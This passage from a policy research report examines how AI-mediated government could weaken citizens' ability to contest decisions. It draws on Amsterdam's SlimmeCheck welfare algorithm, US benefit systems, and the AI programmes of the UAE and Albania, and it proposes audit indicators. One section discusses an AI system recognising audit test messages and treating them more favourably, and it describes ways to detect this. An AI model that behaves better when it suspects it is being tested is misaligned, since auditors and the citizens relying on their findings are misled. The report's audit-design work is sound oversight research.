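Governments can also require private companies to use AI against dissent. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023) found that at least 22 of 70 countries required online platforms to use automated systems to remove illegal content. The laws often cover political, social or religious speech that international human rights standards protect. Vietnam, for example, told companies to use AI against "toxic" content, a category that includes independent reporting and dissent.

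The count measures how common these laws were in 2023, but not how much content platforms removed or how much of that content was political. Measuring that would take test posts like those of King and colleagues. Freedom House adds that automation makes censorship harder to detect and hides the state's role.

Automated censorship may also have improved a great deal since the Chinese experiment. In 2013 the keyword software was so poor that human censors had to correct it, and King and colleagues estimated that Chinese internet firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. A language model that can tell a protest from praise for an anti-corruption policy could do much of that work before a post appears. Researchers who only watched for deleted posts would then find very few, so it would be more important for them to submit test posts of their own.

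### Risks to the people who send the messages

Audits deceive officials and take up their time. University review boards approved both Chinese experiments. Chen and colleagues asked only for information and chose Dibao partly because it was a common topic on the forums. They did not tell officials about the test afterwards because reading the explanation would have taken more time and might have made officials suspicious of real applicants.

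The researchers also had to protect themselves and their assistants. Chen and colleagues recruited no real families, and when a website demanded a telephone number, address or identity number, they made one up at random. This kept volunteers out of danger, but a random telephone number may belong to somebody. If an official had taken the hint of collective action seriously and called, that person would have had to explain a threat they had never made.

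This approach might not work at all with an AI-run government. If residents have to log in with a verified identity, researchers cannot send messages from invented people. They also cannot measure how the government treats a sender afterward unless the sender is a real person whose benefits might change. They would need volunteers who understood that a request to book a hall could stay on their record for years, and in a harsh dictatorship it would probably be wrong to ask people to take that risk.

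It would be safer for a law to let an independent auditor create test identities in the live system, each with a home, an income and a benefit history. Governments with little to hide are the most likely to agree. If a government refused, citizens would lack one of the few direct ways to check whether it was suppressing dissent, but the refusal would not prove that it was.

### Whether the system could recognise a test

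Chen and colleagues thought officials were very unlikely to notice their experiment, because county governments were fragmented and search engines did not index all the posts. A national AI system might receive all 2,103 letters and could easily notice that men with the same name in different counties all had a sick mother, a son at school and an unemployed wife.

If the system treated suspected tests more generously, the audit would understate the problem. Suppose the true gap between neutral and political requests is 10 points, but the system recognises 60% of the test messages and treats the neutral and political ones among them equally. The measured gap would shrink to 4 points. With a standard error of 2.9, the researchers could not rule out chance, and the government could claim to have passed.

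Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by varying the wording, spreading the messages over months and basing them on real requests, as King and colleagues did with their posts. They can also check whether the system recognises tests by making some obvious on purpose, for example by sending half the messages in a single afternoon from new accounts and the rest over several months from accounts with an ordinary history. If the political gap were 2 points in the obvious half and 10 points in the other, the system would probably be behaving better when it detected a test.

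Equal gaps would be less informative, because the system might have recognised both halves or neither. The researchers would then need records of how it treated real residents who made similar requests.

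## Automated benefit decisions and the right to challenge them

Appeals are good evidence of how a government treats real residents, because each one is a small act of dissent by someone with something to lose. Most people never organise a march, but many will dispute a refused benefit or a demand for repayment. An AI-run government would make a great many such decisions, and the chance of getting a wrong one changed is a basic part of contestation.

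### What Amsterdam's system predicted

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing SlimmeCheck ("Smart Check"), an algorithm to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which authorities using a national algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

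Caseworkers screened each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped SlimmeCheck would take over the screening, reduce the number of people investigated and find more errors.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Staff could see which characteristics had raised a score. A flag did not automatically lead to a refusal. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a public list of government algorithms, the city promised that one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide.

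The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the scores were accurate for training data split evenly between the two labels, and 7% of real applications needed investigation. A score of 0.56 means that the applicant's details are 0.56/0.44 ≈ 1.27 times as common among cases that need investigation as among the rest. The real chance that this application needs one is

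(1.27 × 0.07) ÷ (1.27 × 0.07 + 0.93) ≈ 9%.

The model would flag applications just above the threshold as more likely than not to need investigation, but about nine in ten of them would not need it.

### The objections and the pilot

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data was disproportionate. It also objected to using age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables but continued. An appeal can show that a decision was wrong for one person, but it is a poor way to argue that the city should not score applicants at all.

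The city then tried the model on recent applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

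The second row suggests a bias against non-Dutch applicants and the third a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the measure in the second row as its definition of fairness, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Developers reweighted the training cases until the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.

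In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the adjusted model, and the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly any better at finding problems. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because it is based on an analysis of the pilot's results, while the city's summary gives no figures. But the model replaced the old screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applications.

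The city may well have been right that the evidence of bias was inconclusive. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. At higher rates of wrongful flags, the same 22% relative difference would be harder to attribute to chance.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, ended the SlimmeCheck pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on the pilot, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to using caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. The Algorithm Register lists SlimmeCheck as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

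Two months after the pilot ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council. In its decision, the municipality did not mention SlimmeCheck but cited an evaluation that found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A successor body's rules exclude people whose membership of the old council has ended, though this may just be a term limit (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

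Appeal statistics would have missed much of the harm that SlimmeCheck could do. Someone who was wrongly flagged and then got the benefit had been investigated, and perhaps delayed, but had no refusal to appeal. The city found the problem because it counted wrongful flags.

### Who pays for a mistake

The American systems in Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, show what can happen when officials do not stop in time. Dedyaev followed six state and county systems and rated each at two or three points in its history. One rating covers the quality of appeals:

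| Rating | What a recipient can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is no appeal, or only a formality |
| 1 | An appeal exists, but the recipient bears the burden and cost |
| 2 | Appeals work, and penalties stop during the review |
| 3 | Appeals work, and the state bears the cost of its errors |

Michigan's MiDAS system automatically accused people of unemployment fraud and demanded repayment with a penalty. It falsely accused about 40,000 people. Its rating fell from 1 to 0. A single administrative decision started the accusations, and undoing them took nine years of lawsuits and legislation, plus a $20 million settlement, an average of about $500 per person falsely accused.

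Los Angeles County also uses a predictive model, but to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help. If the model is wrong, someone may get help they didn't need. The system makes no decisions against recipients, so nobody has anything to appeal. Zero appeals would therefore not be alarming there the way they would be in Michigan.

Dedyaev argues that welfare systems both support and control people, and that ordinary politics pushes them towards control because officials can count money saved more easily than hardship prevented. New York's labour department, for instance, publicised more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud" but could not document the figure for state auditors. Its appeals got worse, with live agents hard to reach and an appeal board that presumed guilt, but their rating stayed at 1, on a four-level scale that can hide a lot of deterioration.

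The study gives good examples of this drift but cannot show how common it is. Dedyaev chose the six cases for their roles in the theory and rated them alone, and the cases with the most documents are those where people had already gone to court. None of the six abandoned control through an ordinary management decision, but Amsterdam did. Doing so was probably easier there because SlimmeCheck was still a pilot and the childcare scandal had made officials cautious.

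### Safeguards that exist only on paper

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared SlimmeCheck with five other systems:

- Flock Safety's licence plate cameras in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, China
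- Sfera, the facial recognition payment system in the Moscow metro

They traced each one through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that could help a government act in an authoritarian way.

A safeguard is symbolic when it exists but nobody meaningfully enforces it, so it makes the system look legitimate without restraining it. The Israeli military said that analysts verified Lavender's targets, but investigative reporters found that the analysts spent only about 20 seconds checking whether a target was male. American police have to record why they search Flock's data, but the reasons they give are often too vague for an auditor to use.

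Sania and colleagues found enabling features, such as merged databases and weak enforcement of rules, in both democracies and autocracies. The finding is a good reason not to assume that a system is under control because its country holds free elections. It does not show that the risk is equal everywhere, since they studied only six systems, all for surveillance or predictive policing, and left features that prevent abuse for later work.

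*Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) points out that the symbolic safeguards were in the American and Israeli systems, while the Chinese and Russian systems enabled control of information. Some of this difference may reflect the available evidence, because showing that staff ignore a safeguard requires knowing how they work day to day, which is harder to find out in Xinjiang than in Illinois.

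Sania and colleagues criticise SlimmeCheck for its early bias against people with a migration background, but note that it is the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. Its bias test was more than symbolic, because the result ended the project. The Participation Council's advice is harder to classify, since it changed the model but could not stop the pilot.

### Whether faster service makes up for lost control

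In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested whether people would accept a weaker right to appeal if the service were fast enough. Their online sample of 1,198 people in Britain read about tax, welfare and bail decisions. For each subject, the text described either human officials or an AI system that was faster or more consistent. Some of the AI versions added a problem: the state could no longer manage without the AI, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could explain them. Respondents then rated their trust in government and their sense of having lost control from 1 to 7.

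| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but the state depends on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| The same, but hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| The same, but impossible to explain | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Efficiency raised trust but did not offset the loss of control. Even when the text mentioned only advantages, people felt less in control than they did with human officials.

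In the results for welfare alone, describing the benefits of AI raised trust by 0.67 points, and the small rise in the sense of lost control could be due to chance. When the text added that an AI handled the first appeal and that human review was hard to get, the sense of lost control was 1.14 points higher than with human officials. Trust was only 0.20 points lower, which could also be due to chance. A government that surveyed only trust might therefore not notice that it had blocked appeals.

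These were reactions to invented scenarios, and the versions with problems included a long, very critical paragraph, so real changes might have smaller effects. People also have to know about a blocked appeal before they can resent it. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly, so adding one might not win people over. People's sense of control is weak evidence of how much control they have, so researchers also need to look at what happens to appeals.

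### What a falling appeal rate can mean

Two obvious indicators are the number of appeals per 1,000 adverse decisions, such as refusals, cuts and penalties, and the share of appeals that reverse the decision. Let *e* be the share of adverse decisions that are wrong and *a* the chance that a wronged person appeals. If only wronged people appeal, then

appeals per 1,000 adverse decisions = 1,000 × *e* × *a*.

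The rate falls if the agency makes fewer mistakes or if fewer people manage to challenge them. The table shows a hypothetical agency that refuses 10,000 applications a year. It compares a year before the agency adopts an AI system with two possible years afterwards.

| | Before | Better decisions | Blocked appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a wronged person appeals | 40% | 40% | 10% |
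| Appeals | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Appeals per 1,000 refusals | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals that succeed | 600 | 150 | 150 |
| Share reversed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong refusals never corrected | 1,400 | 350 | 1,850 |

In both cases, the appeal rate falls by three quarters and the share of appealed decisions that are reversed stays the same, so neither indicator can be used to tell the cases apart. When appeals are blocked, more than five times as many people remain wrongly refused as in the other case.

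Deciding a random sample again would separate the two. If independent reviewers took 500 refusals at random, they would find about 25 wrong ones (5%, give or take 2 points) in the agency that had improved, and about 100 (20%, give or take 3.5 points) in the one that had blocked appeals. Dividing successful appeals by the estimated number of wrong refusals then gives the share of mistakes that appeals correct:

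150 ÷ 500 = 30% with better decisions, and 150 ÷ 2,000 = 7.5% with blocked appeals.

The reviewers should not see the original decision or use the same software, and they should be able to ask applicants for missing documents. Amsterdam admitted that its label for applications worth investigating was open to interpretation. Some disagreement is therefore inevitable, and two reviewers should decide some of the files separately to show how often careful people differ. The city's own reinvestigations were a useful start, but they covered only applications the model had flagged, so they could not show what it had missed.

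A sample should also include approvals, because people rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour or payments that officials made for political reasons, as some officials did in China's Dibao programme. Researchers could then interview people who were wrongly refused but had not appealed. Some may not have known that they could, some may have given up, and others may have feared that an appeal would lead to an investigation.

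### Reaching someone who can change the result

An appeal is of little use if it only reaches the same system again. A third indicator is how long people take to reach a human with the power to change the result, and it has to include those who never reach one. If 300 of 1,000 people get through, typically in five days, and the other 700 give up, an average based on the 300 would look excellent. The share of all 1,000 who get through within 30 days, here at most 30%, gives a more accurate picture because it counts the people who gave up.

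The human also has to use that power. Suppose an official approves 9,990 of 10,000 refusals that an AI system proposes, and a random sample later finds that 5% of the approved refusals were wrong. The official stopped at most ten mistakes and let about 500 through, so the safeguard would be symbolic even if every letter was signed.

People also need reasons that they can dispute. If a refusal letter gives an applicant's monthly income as €1,450 when they earned €1,045, they can spot the swapped digits, but a letter that says only "you do not meet the criteria" gives them nothing to correct. Independent advisers could read a sample of letters and record how many state the fact and the rule behind the refusal. Clear reasons do not make a system fair, though. SlimmeCheck could show what had raised each score, but the city still could not rule out discrimination.

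The last indicator is whether the agency obeys the courts. New York's auditors strongly criticised the state's fraud detection system, but they had no power to enforce their findings and the system stayed in place. Researchers could record the share of court rulings that an agency carries out on time, and whether it reopens similar cases. If a court rejects a calculation that affected 5,000 people and the agency repays only the person who sued, it has obeyed the ruling without correcting the other 4,999 cases. An agency could also keep a perfect record by settling with everyone who looked likely to win, so that no court ruled on the system.

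## The United Arab Emirates and Albania: two governments giving work to AI

The governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Albania are both giving work to AI. The UAE, a wealthy federation of seven Gulf monarchies, wants AI agents to take over half of its federal government's operations. In July 2024 a UAE court sentenced 43 people to life in prison after a mass trial of government critics. Albania has put a chatbot in its cabinet. In November 2025 an Albanian court suspended the deputy prime minister, whom prosecutors accuse of rigging a tender.

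| | UAE | Albania |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2023 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index | 0.08 | roughly 0.4 |
| Freedom House score, 2025 edition | 18 out of 100 (Not Free) | 68 out of 100 (Partly Free) |
| Transparency International's corruption score, 2024 (100 is very clean) | 68 | 42 |

The V-Dem score for the UAE is for 2025, and the one for Albania is an approximate figure for recent years.

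### What the Emirates plan to automate

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced a plan to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. An AI agent can carry out a multi-step task, such as checking an application, asking for a missing document and issuing a permit. The sheikh spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said the government would assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopted the technology.

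This encourages ministers to hurry and gives them little reason to stop. An Emirati minister who ended a pilot over possible discrimination, as Amsterdam's alderman did, might get a worse assessment.

The UAE spent most of the first months preparing. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, reports that the government unveiled four agents in May and in June began 90-day sprints in which 50 federal bodies would build their own. It also surveyed its services to decide which to convert first, and in September a ministerial council cleared the project for implementation. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform for these agents, on 25 November. The Cabinet approved a wider strategy at the same time, and two days later the government announced 17 partners for the platform, according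 to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026).

| Part of the programme | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents for purchasing, tax audits, customer service and IT support | Launched in May |
| AI adviser to the Cabinet | Launched |
| FedAI platform | Approved, with its first partners named |
| Mira, an assistant for the public | Due in March 2027 |
| AI training for 80,000 federal employees | Target, with nine technology companies helping |
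| Half of sectors, services and operations | Target for about April 2028 |

Most of the first four agents help staff rather than replace them. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes a purchasing agent that supports procurement teams, a tax agent that helps verify data, and a customer service agent that finds information for employees dealing with customers. The IT agent also manages some services itself. None of these descriptions suggests that an agent decides alone who gets a benefit, so the UAE does not yet clearly have AI-mediated governance.

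The Cabinet's own adviser is more ambitious. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse proposed policies and laws, assess their effects and make recommendations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. They draw on an approved set of sources, so whoever approves the sources has a lot of influence over the advice. If the list left out human rights reports, ministers could receive a careful analysis of a new policing law with no mention of wrongful arrests.

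It will be hard to tell whether the UAE has reached its main target. The April announcement was about autonomous decisions, but *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) describes a move to models "supported by" AI agents, which could include a clerk who uses an agent to look things up. The result also depends on whether officials count services or transactions. The federal government has 1,633 digital services. If the busiest tenth handled 90% of transactions, officials could convert half of the services, leaving out the busiest, and affect less than 10% of transactions. Converting only the busiest tenth would affect 90%.

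Another target is to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%. This presumably means reducing errors, perhaps from 10% of decisions to 1%, because accuracy can't rise by 90% if officials already get nine in ten decisions right. The strategy also aims to at least halve the time government operations take. A government could meet both targets by processing protest requests quickly and without mistakes, even if it refused every one.

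### Good services and almost no legal opposition

The UAE already provides good services by most available measures. The government reports that federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in 2025 and that customer satisfaction with priority services reached 92%. Residents pay no tax on their wages, and citizens get free public health care and schooling. About nine in ten residents are foreigners. They receive fewer benefits, and the state can deport them.

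The UAE bans political parties. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the president. The 40-member Federal National Council can advise on laws but cannot block them. The rulers appoint half of the council and voters elect the other half, but the rulers decide which citizens may vote. In 2023 they chose about 399,000.

Anyone who wants to hold a public gathering in the UAE needs the government's permission. In July 2024 Bangladeshi migrants there protested against the government of Bangladesh, and within days a court sentenced 57 of them to prison, three of them for life. The UAE's president pardoned them that September, but other migrants had already learned that they could be imprisoned for protesting, even about something unrelated to the UAE.

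The law also punishes people who damage the state's reputation online. In 2017 police arrested Ahmed Mansoor, an engineer who had publicised human rights abuses, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison, largely for what he had posted. A mass trial of 94 people in 2013 had led to 69 convictions, mostly of people linked to Islah, an Islamist movement that had called for political reform. Many of the same people were tried again in the case that ended in July 2024. Besides the 43 life sentences, the court sentenced ten people to between 10 and 15 years in prison.

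The court found that the defendants had set up a terrorist organisation. United Nations experts and human rights groups called the trial unfair. The convictions are weaker evidence of guilt than an independent court's would be, because the executive has great influence over Emirati judges.

All of this happened before the AI programme, so AI did not cause the lack of opposition. V-Dem's score was already too low to fall much further.

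### The government's own case

Emirati officials argue that the programme will improve people's lives and that humans will stay in charge. The principle "human leads, AI enables" guided a workshop for more than 100 federal officials in August, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, has described a federal "control tower" that records what the agents do and how they reach decisions, which lets staff and other AI systems audit them continuously (Khalil, *Omar Al Olama*, 2026).

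Defenders of the political system add that Emiratis can take a problem to a ruler in person at a majlis, a traditional open meeting. The country is also rich and safe, and many citizens may sincerely prefer its political system to the more turbulent politics of some of its neighbours. That possibility deserves to be taken seriously even though the government benefits from it.

The control tower could be a good safeguard against malfunctions, but it would help people challenge the government only if someone outside the government could use the tower's records. If an official told an agent to delay a critic's business licence, an auditor checking whether agents followed instructions would find nothing wrong.

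The promise of human leadership does not specify which humans will lead, and even an official who carefully checks every automated decision answers to the rulers, not to voters. In April the Cabinet also approved a policy that lets federal bodies, local bodies and private companies share data the state has collected once. This will save people from filling in the same form twice, and the policy includes a promise to protect privacy. But the police could also use the shared data to see who has applied for what, as might happen if China connected its Dibao records to police databases.

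### Albania's AI minister

In January 2025, Albania's government launched a chatbot called Diella, meaning "sun", on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. It answered questions and guided people through procedures. A few months later it gained a talking avatar in traditional dress, according to the Swiss journalist Nicole Anliker.

That September Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella to his cabinet. He promised that it would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and that nobody could bribe or threaten it. The government gave no details of human oversight, according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, so the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* calls the appointment symbolic.

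By August 2026 the promise had become more modest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Rama now planned for Diella to eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had still not fully explained how. In an undated government statement, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. On 17 November 2026 Diella presented a new system of centralised purchasing, according to Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), but presenting a policy is very different from awarding a contract. Diella still seems to be a guide to public services and a spokesperson, so Albania is even further from AI-mediated governance than the UAE.

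### The investigation of the agency that built Diella

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which reports to the prime minister, developed Diella with Microsoft. In December 2025 the country's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, accused AKSHI's director and deputy director of working with criminals to control tenders, according to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). A court put both women under house arrest.

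Prosecutors allege that officials rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had not indicted any of them, so the allegations had not been tested at trial. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case does not show that the chatbot was a product of corruption.

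The allegations are relevant to whether people can contest government decisions because they include threats against people who complained. In its official statement, quoted by Tirana Times, SPAK accuses the suspects of using violence and intimidation to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

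If this is true, a fall in appeals against AKSHI's tenders would have been a sign of fear. An AI system that could not be bribed would not have solved the problem either. If criminals frightened off the best two of five bidders, the system could score the remaining three perfectly and still give the contract to a company that should have lost. Detecting the crime would require finding out why the other two dropped out, and they might be too frightened to say.

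### How Albanians have challenged their government

Opposition politicians called Diella's ministerial status unconstitutional. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, they banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. In 2026 the actor Anila Bisha took the government to court, alleging that it had used her face and voice without permission. The government denies misusing them.

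In a separate case, SPAK announced on 31 October 2025 that it had indicted Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister, over a €190 million road tunnel. A special court suspended her in November, Rama challenged the suspension, and the Constitutional Court reinstated her until its final ruling, according to International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025). Protesters then camped outside the prime minister's office without permission. Police intervened in January, and several protesters were injured in the clashes.

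By October 2026 the investigation covered 12 tenders and 32 defendants, only one of them in custody, according to Albanian Daily News' *Businessmen Among 32 Defendants in Major Public Tender Investigation* (2026). In November, Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026) put the value of the contracts at about €400 million. Balluku faces trial but may be innocent.

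Journalists have also scrutinized the government. They investigated the unusually high profits of AKSHI's contractors. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asked who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In *Albanian Drug Trafficking Investigation Overlaps with Probe into Planned Resort*, OCCRP used court documents to report on another scandal that had shaken Rama's government, this one over a resort in a protected lagoon.

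### Why scandals can be a good sign

Someone who compared only headlines would probably conclude that the Emirates were much better governed. But the number of scandals depends on how much wrongdoing there is and how much of it comes to light:

visible scandals = wrongdoing × chance of exposure.

If officials rig 50 tenders and prosecutors and journalists expose 40% of them, the public sees 20 scandals. If nobody can investigate the same 50 tenders, the public sees none, just as it would if every tender were honest. Albania's scandals are therefore evidence both that officials may be corrupt and that other people can accuse them.

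The clean record in the Emirates is moderately good evidence that everyday administration is honest, but very weak evidence that people can safely oppose the government. It also does not prove that the government is hiding something. Transparency International's index, which draws on the views of experts and businesspeople, rates the UAE as much less corrupt than Albania. People who do business in both countries would probably notice if officials kept asking for bribes, but they would be less likely to notice if an AI system treated a dissident's family unfairly.

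Albanians' ability to challenge their government also has serious limits. Rama won a fourth term in 2025, two months after his government blocked TikTok, which it blamed for violence among young people. His opponents called the block censorship. If the alleged threats against bidders happened, they were an attack on the right to complain. Prosecutors have accused powerful people in the AKSHI and Balluku cases but have not yet convicted them. Even so, Albanians can publicly challenge their government in many ways that could send Emiratis to prison.

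### What outsiders can observe

| | UAE | Albania |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is supposed to do | Detailed targets, but no clear definition of "half" | A broad promise, with no full account of its role in tenders |
| What AI decides in practice | Official descriptions, and logs for internal auditors | The chatbot's answers, but no visible decisions on tenders |
| Unfair decisions | Little, unless officials publish data or a victim takes the risk of speaking | Lawsuits, prosecutors' statements and press reports, except where threats have silenced people |
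| Private opinion | Official satisfaction figures, with little independent political polling | Independent polls and competitive elections |
| Treatment of critics | Laws, known trials and the accounts of exiles and families | Mostly public, including clashes with police |

The UAE has published more about its AI plans than Albania has, but outsiders can check much less of what it publishes. An Albanian who doubted that a tender was fair could go to the losing bidder, the prosecutor or an opposition politician. Someone with the same doubt in the UAE would depend mostly on the government and on people who had left the country.

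After March 2027, outside researchers might be able to do some testing by sending Mira matched requests like those described in the section on test messages. But if users had to log in with a real Emirati digital identity, the tests could endanger the volunteers who sent them.

### Why a state might stop listening

Rama recommended Diella as a minister nobody could bribe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that AI systems under a government's control would not take part in corruption, but they also would not challenge authority on grounds of conscience. A state that wants more control might value both qualities.

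Kulveit and colleagues think elections give governments a reason to treat citizens well, but that governments' need for people may matter even more. Governments need workers to tax, officials to run the administration, and police and soldiers to keep them in power. Officials can use their judgement to soften a harsh rule. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to shoot, and a government that mistreats their families risks losing their loyalty. Historically, the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

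The effect on taxes is easy to illustrate. Suppose a state gets 70% of its revenue from people's work and spending, and a month-long strike halves both. The state loses

70% × ½ × 1/12 ≈ 2.9%

of its yearly revenue. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and people's work and spending provide only 20%, the same strike costs the state about 0.8%. The strikers have done just as much, but the government has much less reason to negotiate.

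AI could reduce a government's need for taxpayers, officials and police at the same time, and help it predict protests. The government could then ignore citizens or take away their rights with fewer consequences. This could happen without anyone planning it, since each ministry might adopt AI because it was cheaper or because other countries had it, and citizens would lose influence as a side effect.

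Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version of this outcome relative disempowerment. Crime and petty corruption might fall and services might improve. People might still vote, but they would have little effect on what the state did. The present indicators are meant to detect a situation very close to this one. In the more extreme version, absolute disempowerment, the state stops serving human interests at all.

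### What the Emirates suggest about the theory

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, as an example of governments that need their citizens less. The UAE has long been one, although it introduced a sales tax in 2018 and a tax on company profits in 2023. Foreigners also do most of the work there, as AI might elsewhere, so Emirati citizens have already experienced some of what the theory predicts.

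They have little political power, as the theory predicts, but they are not poor. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the same theory to AI and goes too far when it lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in "abject poverty". Saudi Arabia's Human Development Index is about 0.90. Judging by the Gulf states, a government can keep providing for citizens whose work it does not need, at least while it is rich and the citizens are few. But the rulers decide how long this continues, and the migrants, whose work the state does need, have even less say than the citizens. A state's need for people's labour therefore does not guarantee them political rights when it can replace them with other workers.

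Norway is a harder case for the theory. It grew rich from oil without becoming a dictatorship, because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. If institutions can survive when a government stops depending on taxpayers, it matters a great deal whether a country builds strong ones before it automates. Albania still has time to strengthen its courts and parliament before AI does much of its government's work, while the UAE would be automating a state that already has few checks on it.

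Automation would also make the state depend on technology companies. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services are among those training Emirati officials, and a government that ran on their systems would have to listen to them. That might restrain the government in some ways, but the companies have no particular reason to speak up for a jailed blogger.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future without testing its claims on data. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by examining the mechanisms they rely on. The UAE and Albania could eventually help test some of these mechanisms, but neither has automated enough yet.

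### What would count as early evidence

The two countries' political scores cannot support or refute the theory by themselves, because they differed long before the AI systems existed. Researchers would need to look for changes that follow automation.

| Change to look for | Would support the theory | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints in the UAE | People win fewer justified complaints at bodies that automate early | They win as many as before, or more |
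| Emirati officials | Numbers fall, and those who remain can no longer override a decision | Trained staff keep the power to override and use it |
| A fall in UAE oil revenue | Services for citizens shrink while security spending does not | The government protects services first |
| Appeals against Albanian tenders | Losing bidders get no usable reasons and stop appealing | They get reasons, and some of them win |
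| Access to Albanian AI records | The government refuses to give them to prosecutors or parliament | Investigators get them and can use them in court |

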